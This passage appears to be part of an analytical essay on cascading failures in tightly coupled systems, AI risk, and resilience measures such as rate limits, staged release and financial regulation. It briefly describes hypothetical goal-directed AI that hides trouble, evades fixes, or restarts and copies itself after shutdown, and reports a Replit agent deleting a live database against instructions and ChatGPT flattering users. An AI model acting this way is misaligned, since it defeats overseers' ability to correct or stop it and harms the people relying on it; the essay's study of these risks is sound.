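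Permanent losses are easy to find, though many are small. An investor who sold at half price during the flash crash never got the money back. The Patriot system's timing fault led to 28 deaths. AI adds another kind of permanent loss, because anyone who obtains a model can copy it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that a leaked model could spread beyond its developers' control, and nobody could recall the copies.

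Designers can make some losses reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that systems let people reverse any action that changes something. An agent that books trucks might, for example, have an hour to cancel each booking free of charge. This works only if someone notices the mistake within the hour.

The premises hold well enough to show that an obedient AI system could ruin a firm or kill people, but a catastrophe for humanity would require much more.

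### How a coupled failure differs from a system with goals

| | Coupled failure | System with a persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| **When people try a fix** | Does not adapt, though the fix may have side effects | May look for a way around it |
| **Signs of trouble** | Visible but often confusing | May hide them |
| **After a shutdown** | Stays off unless people or automatic controls restart it | May try to restart or copy itself |
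| **When capital, load or stock runs out** | Often stops | May look for more |

A system that can adapt is much harder to stop. Suppose a trading program can reach the market by any of ten routes, and engineers close nine. If a faulty program always uses the same route and the engineers don't know which, they have a 90 percent chance of stopping it. A system with the goal of continuing to trade could try every route until it found the open one.

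Coupled failures can look like resistance to correction. During the Amazon Web Services outage, automatic checks kept taking servers out of service. But when engineers switched off the response that was removing working capacity, nothing in the system looked for another way to remove it.

A failure that stops only when it runs out of resources can still do serious damage. A faulty purchasing program with £1 million in its account can lose all of it. If the company tops up the account automatically whenever the balance falls below £100,000, the program can go on spending until the company runs out of money. A blackout also stops spreading when there is little left to disconnect, but by then most customers have lost power.

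Some processes without goals can adapt and find new resources. Critch and Krueger give the example of a virus, which can kill a much more intelligent host as a side effect of copying itself, because it only has to get past the immune system. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Their definition does not require the technology to have goals or to be an agent.

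A failure that could copy itself would therefore be much more dangerous than any of the accidents in finance, power or logistics described earlier. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers only because the company sent it to them, and it stopped spreading when the company withdrew it. Pathogens do copy themselves, and *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk.

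Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the same defences, such as hardening critical infrastructure, protect against both misuse and AI systems with harmful goals. The AI Futures Project argues that controlling AI is not enough without alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people want. This argument has little relevance to failures caused by tight coupling, since a pump or a forecasting model has no aims to align. It matters more for a system that might learn from each failed attempt to stop it.

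### Recovering after correction has failed

Spain's engineers could not stop the collapse of their grid, but they had it running again about 16 hours later. Recovery has a deadline too:

time to restore < time the means of recovery last

Suppose engineers need 16 hours to restart a grid, and their telephones have 24 hours of backup power. They finish with eight hours to spare. If the blackout covers a larger area, so that the restart takes 30 hours, the telephones fail with six hours of work left. The crews can no longer coordinate, so the remaining work takes much longer than six hours, and other backup supplies start to run out.

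A severe failure is most likely to become a lasting catastrophe when it does irreversible harm, affects such a large area that nobody outside can help, and destroys the means of recovery. Spain had help from its neighbours and some power plants that could restart without outside power. Knight Capital's loss was permanent, but other brokers could still trade. Not all three conditions are necessary, because a failure that killed enough people would be a catastrophe even if every machine worked again the next day.

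Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Perrow that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, so they conclude that organisations should focus on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes as well as on preventing them. They expect this to be harder with AI than with nuclear reactors, because engineers understand the physics of reactors well. At OpenAI, for example, researchers training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers accidentally reversed the sign of its reward during a code clean-up. The model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. Researchers can discard a model that goes wrong in training, but they may not be able to reverse what a model does after a company has connected it to other systems.

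They recommend combining several different safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses, and adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations, though they say these habits are not a cure-all. Safeguards also have to fail independently, but they often fail together when managers are rushing.

War is the clearest example of how a fast failure could meet all three conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine rival armed forces that let AI systems retaliate because people respond too slowly. One system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone knows how it started.

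In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story in two versions. A false alarm leads to war in both, first when retaliation is automatic and then when human operators have orders to retaliate. The operators don't prevent the war because they trust the same faulty system and follow a policy of answering any attack with total destruction. Critch adds that slower wars leave more chances for someone to make peace.

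These scenarios are invented, and the real false alarm of 1979 did not lead to war. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, saying it needs separate study, so their generally reassuring view of accidents does not cover the case where failed correction could do the most harm.

### Why people might keep a harmful system running

Even when a system doesn't resist correction, people may not want to switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could become so enmeshed in power grids or the internet that many people would reject an easy way to deactivate it, because that would be a "reliability hazard". They call AI "selfish" when it gains influence at people's expense in ways like this, even if it has no idea what a human is. Although the word suggests a motive, people can come to depend on a system that has none.

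Suppose a fault in a routing system costs a freight company £2 million a day. The company still has enough planners to do much of the work by hand, so switching the system off would cost £1 million a day, and the company switches it off. If the same fault occurs ten years later, when most of the planners have left, switching the system off would cost £10 million a day, so the company keeps it running while it looks for a repair. Both decisions are sensible, but in the second case the harm continues. If the fault gets worse before the repair is ready, the company may have no good option left.

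#### Competition

Competition can have the same effect on a whole industry. Suppose ten firms each use a program that saves its owner £1 million a year but causes £3 million of damage, shared equally among the ten. Each firm gains £1 million and suffers £3 million, so all of them would be better off without the programs. But a firm that switches off only its own program gives up £1 million and avoids just £300,000 of damage, because the other nine programs keep running.

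Critch calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one part, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, wrote in a comment on Critch's essay that the structure of a market can be more informative about the outcome than the choices of particular firms.

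Critch's main example is the "Production Web", a fictional network of automated companies that gradually displaces people from the economy. In one version, governments can't shut it down without fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. The story is weak evidence about systems without goals, because the companies pursue production and defend their facilities. But people's dependence on the companies would be an obstacle to shutting them down even if the companies did neither.

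Critch also argues that building tightly coupled systems is such a process, because engineers often fix the problems of tight coupling by adding more of it. The history is more mixed. The manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor gave up its faster design after the accident, and CrowdStrike began releasing its rule files in stages, though both made these changes only after serious harm.

#### Structural risk

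In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed a "structural perspective", which also asks how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives change the way people use technology. They wrote that in many situations, changing one person's or organisation's behaviour would barely change the risk. They gave the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

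European railway timetables before the First World War were a tightly coupled system without computers. They were so interlocked that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked as planned and nobody misused them. Others dispute how much the railways mattered.

Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

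In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah commented that the word "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. The Uber death was partly structural and partly the fault of particular engineers, who made the decision under pressures that others might also have given in to.

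#### Whether regulation can break the pattern

Narayanan and Kapoor see races to cut safety as an old problem with known remedies. They point to garment factories, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies saved money by letting others bear the cost of accidents until regulation made the companies pay. In the example of the ten firms, if a law charged each firm for the full £3 million of damage from its program, each would be £2 million better off switching the program off. They also argue that safety can help a company compete. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because Cruise lost its licence.

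They acknowledge that this worked poorly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Failures in coupled systems are often just as hard to attribute. Specialists argued about the flash crash for years, and the companies involved in the Iberian blackout still dispute who was responsible. A regulator can't charge a firm for damage that nobody can trace to it, so it may have to require safeguards in advance.

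Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to compete by neglecting safety, because accidents mainly harm the country that allowed them. This is less true where countries share infrastructure. For example, Portugal had stricter voltage limits than Spain but still lost power when Spain's grid collapsed.

### Whether small failures add up

A series of small failures might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The "decisive" way is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. The "accumulative" way is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes "unrecoverable collapse".

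The second idea applies only when recovery is incomplete. Suppose a society has reserves of 100, each shock uses up 20, and people rebuild only 15 before the next one. After 16 shocks and recoveries, the reserves are down to 20, and the seventeenth shock uses up the rest, even though it is no larger than the first, which the society survived easily. If people had time to rebuild all 20 after each shock, the reserves would never run down.

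Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic upheaval have weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack makes services take longer to restore, and the earlier damage brings the deadline for recovery closer.

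Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is better evidence for rapid spread than for permanent collapse, because the world recovered much of its normal activity afterwards. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis, and for monitoring that could detect weakening before it reached a critical point.

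Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual damage but think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers. The scenario therefore shows less about failures in which nobody intends harm, although a large accidental blackout might have many of the same effects.

Their own answer is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes making harm less likely when a shock arrives and less severe if it happens. They want to avoid single points of failure, and concede that an accident at a large enough company could be catastrophic. For example, if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a huge scale. They therefore favour many AI suppliers, openly available models and several regulators.

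Relying on many AI suppliers conflicts with protecting against systems that have goals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading powerful AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, while restricting it to a few companies would leave everyone more exposed if one of them failed. Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers showed that having many suppliers only partly protects against coupled failures.

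The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that Thompson accepts much of their view of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They argue that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to strengthen defences.

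Their reply is mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the defences would also help after an accident. A hospital that can work without its network is better prepared for both an attack and a faulty update. But they admit that power grids, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive, while resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many organisations. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

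## Ways to keep systems loosely coupled

A loosely coupled system needs slack, which engineers have to build in before anything goes wrong. They can slow what passes between parts, hold bigger reserves, or build parts that can run alone. These measures cost money or slow the system down every day, but they help only when something fails.

### Rate limits and deliberate delay

A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time. Suppose a faulty AI agent pays 20 false invoices a minute, each for £10,000. The company loses £1 million in five minutes. If the bank accepts only two payments a minute from the agent, the same loss takes 50 minutes. The company will hardly notice the limit on a quiet day, but on a day with 2,000 genuine invoices, the last payment goes out more than 16 hours after the first. A deliberate delay holds every action for a set time, as a trading pause does, so that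 someone can react before the action takes effect.

In the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, engineers used rate limits and restarts to free a stuck control system in 74 minutes, but the limits caused some customer requests to be refused. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the engineers did not begin relaxing the limits until 11:23 a.m., seven hours after imposing them, and new servers did not start normally for all customers until 1:50 p.m. In another service, they held back background jobs to prioritize requests that someone was waiting for.

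Engineers can also put a rate limit on a safeguard. During an AWS outage, automatic health checks took working servers out of service. AWS responded by adding a "velocity control", which caps how much capacity one load balancer (a device that spreads traffic over servers) can remove. The checks can still remove a few broken servers, but a false alarm can no longer remove most of the healthy ones.

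### Larger buffers

During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the data centres of major banks and insurers ran without interruption on their own generators, but their customers did much less business than usual. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial regulators, explains that many branches had no power, internet outages cut customers off from working banking apps, and shops' card terminals lost their connection or ran out of battery.

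In a power cut, a service lasts only as long as the shortest buffer it depends on. If a bank's data centre has fuel for 72 hours, the phone network has batteries for four and the shop's card terminal has a battery for eight, customers can pay by card for four hours. More fuel at the data centre would not extend that time. The bank would do better to pay for bigger batteries in the phone network, but another company owns that network.

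### Partitions that can run alone

A partition is a section of a system that keeps working when the rest fails. Amazon runs its cloud services in separate regions, and customers with copies of their databases outside Virginia could still use them during the outage, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late.

The partitions were also incomplete. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, could not run queries in every region, because a defect made Redshift look up their user accounts in Virginia wherever they were. People are unlikely to find such a link on a diagram, so the surest way to test a partition is to cut it off deliberately and see what stops working.

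Partitions are expensive because they can't share spare capacity. Suppose four regions each need 100 servers at their busiest hour, but those hours differ, so the regions never need more than 300 in total. Four separate pools would need 400 servers, a third more than a shared pool, but a failure in one would leave the other three running. Islands in a power grid have a similar problem, since each has to balance its own supply and demand.

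### Staged release of updates

In a staged release, engineers send an update to a few machines, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then send it to more. Suppose a company has one million machines, and any fault becomes visible within 30 minutes:

| Stage | Starts after | Machines exposed if the fault is caught at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 minutes | 1,000 |
| 1% | 30 minutes | 10,000 |
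| 10% | 60 minutes | 100,000 |
| 100% | 90 minutes | 1,000,000 |

The drawback is a 90-minute delay before most machines get the update. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file in 2024, and on this schedule the file would have reached only a tenth of the machines by then.

Small first stages can miss rare faults. If an update crashes one machine in 5,000, the chance of seeing at least one crash is only 18 percent in the first 1,000 machines and 86 percent in the first 10,000. But a fault that rare would crash only about 200 of the full million machines, so missing it does little harm. An update that breaks every machine of a type the early stages left out is much worse.

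The schedule also depends on someone noticing the fault within half an hour, which is a poor assumption for learned components. OpenAI took three days to recognise that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a trial with a few users had not revealed the problem. If each of the three half-hour waits took three days instead, the schedule would grow from 90 minutes to nine days.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, adopted staged release for changes to its settings after two outages. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and the second affected roughly 28 percent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes on 5 December. Cloudflare had already been releasing software in stages, but it sent settings changes to hundreds of data centres almost at once. The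 November change was a data file for a machine-learning model that detects bots. The fault was in the program that loaded the file, not in the model's predictions. The program was written on the assumption that the file would always be valid, and it could not keep running when the file wasn't.

Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases settings gradually and automatically restores the old version if it detects trouble. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. The company also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. The work took more than six months of intensive engineering. Even with staged release, one of these services went through more than 50 releases in a week. Cloudflare says the November change would now affect only a small percentage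 of traffic, which is a plausible prediction but not an observed result.

### Limits on what an AI system may do without approval

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that more autonomous assistants have more potential for accidents when people give them a wrong instruction or they misread a right one. A limit built into the software guards against both mistakes. The Replit agent that deleted a live database had been told to change nothing, but it had permission to delete and could not have done the damage without it.

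Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day, and a person must approve the 20 that exceed £5,000. At five minutes each, the approvals take 100 minutes. The agent could still lose up to £4.9 million by sending the other 980 payments, at up to £5,000 each, to the wrong people, so the company also needs a cap on the daily total.

Britain's FCA asked financial firms in 2026 how they use advanced AI models to find security flaws in their own systems. The firms' controls included limits on the models' permissions and human approval for riskier actions. The drawback was a backlog, and several firms said they gained less from autonomous searching when their staff could not keep up with the findings. The FCA did not count the mistakes that approval had prevented, so the benefit is harder to judge than the drawback.

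### Substitutes of a different design

A backup helps most if it doesn't share the main system's faults. Suppose a payments company uses a cloud provider that is down 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If it can run on either of two such providers and their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If one outage in ten has a cause that affects both, such as shared software, that rises to 53 minutes.

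The British payments company Form3 runs its services on several cloud providers at once, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). A company that does this has to build and test its software for each provider and can't easily use features that only one offers.

A standby system that stays idle until needed is simpler, but switching to it takes time. On 27 February 2025, a very rare hardware fault stopped T2, the system that settles large payments between banks in the euro area. The central banks that run T2 moved it to a second site and checked that its records were intact before reopening it. T2 was down for about ten hours, and some people received their salaries and pensions late, according to the European Supervisory Authorities.

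The tools used to repair a system also need a backup. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own security products to reach its systems, so a network-wide outage could lock them out when they needed to fix it. The company has now set up backup access for 18 key services.

### Security patches that can't wait

A staged release is a good idea if waiting is safe. Waiting may not be safe with a security patch, because attackers can learn from the patch how to break into machines that don't have it yet. AI makes this worse by finding more flaws, which means more patches to install, and by helping attackers use each flaw sooner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in May 2026 to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

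Cloudflare's December outage shows the danger of rushing. The change that caused it was meant to protect customers against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages, according to *Code Orange*, Plushcap's summary of the company's account.

Whether to stage a patch depends on how fast attackers are moving. On the 90-minute schedule, the average machine waits about 87 minutes for the patch. If attackers would break into 100 machines an hour with no patch in place, that delay allows about 144 extra break-ins. If the patch has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing every machine it reaches, releasing it to all million machines at once would cause 1,000 crashes on average, while staging would cause one, provided engineers catch the fault at the first stage. If a crash and a break-in do equal harm, staging is the better choice until attackers would break into about 690 machines an hour.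 If a break-in does ten times as much harm, because nobody can recover stolen data, the threshold falls to 69.

A company can shorten the stages for an urgent patch without skipping any. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the NCSC's guidance recommends installing updates automatically by default, but in phases and with "canary" releases, which go to a few machines first.

#### Deciding which patches are urgent

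Organisations can also rush fewer patches. On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones, noting that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The most dangerous flaws have a deadline of three days. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists the four criteria:

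- whether the flaw is exposed to the public internet
- whether attackers are known to have used it
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control it gives them

CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1 percent of its security flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules mandatory on 7 December 2026.

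Three days is ample time for a 90-minute release, even if the software supplier, the cloud provider and the agency each stage the patch in turn. Most of the delay in patching comes from elsewhere. CISA officials cited Verizon figures, also reported by CyberScoop, showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of those already used in attacks, down from 38 percent the year before. The median full fix took 43 days. In its review, the FCA points to the staff who have to validate findings, test patches and approve emergency changes, and asks whether firms can speed up this work without making their systems unstable. Fast patching therefore conflicts with staged release for a small number of flaws, but for most of them a firm could stage its patches and still finish much sooner than it does now.

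### Perrow's warning about safety devices

Perrow warned that a safety device adds another part with its own connections, so it can prevent accidents but also cause them, as one did at the Fermi reactor. Staged release is a good case for testing this warning because it is so widely recommended.

Staged release adds complexity because old and new versions have to work together while the release is under way. If four releases overlap, there may be five versions running, which makes ten pairs that could conflict. Knight Capital's disaster in 2012 began with a staged installation that left new code on seven servers and old code on one, and the same flag had a different meaning in each version. Automatic rollback could also remove a working security patch after a false alarm. A shared release system such as Snapstone connects products that used to be separate, so a fault in it might affect all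 of them.

However, most of these faults leave time for correction. If Snapstone stopped working, the network would probably keep running on its old settings, and people could repair Snapstone without customers noticing. By contrast, false alarms from Amazon's automatic health checks removed capacity that customers were using. Perrow is therefore right about complexity, but staged release loosens coupling enough to be worth it provided that the old and new versions can safely run together and someone checks that every machine received the update, neither of which was true at Knight.

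### Why firms buy too little slack

A firm pays the full cost of its own slack but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a second cloud provider would cost a payments company £4 million a year and prevent an outage that would otherwise happen once every ten years. The outage would cost the company £20 million and its customers £60 million. On average, the second provider would save £8 million a year, twice its cost. But only £2 million of that would go to the company, so paying for the second provider would leave it £2 million a year worse off.

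Customers could in theory close the gap by demanding compensation or paying more for a reliable service. In Europe, however, compensation seems to be rare. Almost a third of the major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025 began with a failure at another organisation, but firms recovered money in only about 3 percent of all incidents. In about half, they reported costs of less than €1,000 or no costs. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some firms left out staff time they should have counted, which would make the true costs higher. Even so, managers who see no reported cost have little reason to pay for backup equipment such as a generator.

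Shared suppliers make the gap wider. The Bank of England's *Joint foreword* (2024) to its rules on such suppliers says the rules exist because large parts of the financial sector rely on a few companies, and disruption at one could spread through the system. A single bank can't do much about this because it has little power to make Amazon or Microsoft redesign their services.

### Britain's limits on disruption

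British financial regulators require firms to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each one. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured in time and any other relevant terms, beyond which customers could suffer intolerable harm or the financial system could be at risk. This makes a recovery window a regulatory requirement. A bank that set a tolerance of 12 hours for payments would have to show that it could restore them within 12 hours of a severe but plausible failure, though it could choose how, for example with a standby data centre or a second supplier.

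Banks, insurers, exchanges and payment firms, among others, had to be ready by 31 March 2025. A year later, the FCA reported that firms had invested in standby data centres, backups that nobody can alter, and other ways to recover. It also recognised that many would struggle to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major supplier outage. These failures are the most likely to affect many firms at once. Decision Focus' *One year in*, a commentary from a company that sells compliance software, also identifies suppliers as the weak spot in firms' maps of their dependencies.

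The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets regulators directly oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. The first four designations, for units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight reports that BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Oversight covers only specific services, and financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

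The regime is too new to have shown results. Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on who should pay for it, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). SureCloud, a compliance software company, notes that new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers start on 18 March 2027.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

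The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires financial firms to report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one, with the cause, about a month later.

DORA also covers suppliers. In November 2025 the EU designated 19 technology companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such companies. The EU's supervisors had set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and prepared to start charging the suppliers fees in 2026 (PwC Legal, 2026). The supervisors can examine a supplier and issue recommendations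 (EBA, *DORA oversight*).

The first year's reports, which cover 3,383 major incidents in 2025, give a rough idea of how failures spread. A third of the incidents crossed a national border, and about 8 percent affected more than ten countries. Two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, and fewer than 18 percent affected other financial firms that dealt with the reporting firm. The supervisors suggest that firms detected failures quickly and contained them.

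That may be right, but the figures can't show that DORA was the reason. Most kinds of firm did not have to report before, so there is no earlier year to compare. One event can also count many times, since each affected firm files its own report. About 15 percent of the incidents are missing because firms had not filed a final report by February 2026, and those could include some of the hardest to resolve. The supervisors also did not count how many incidents involved AI.
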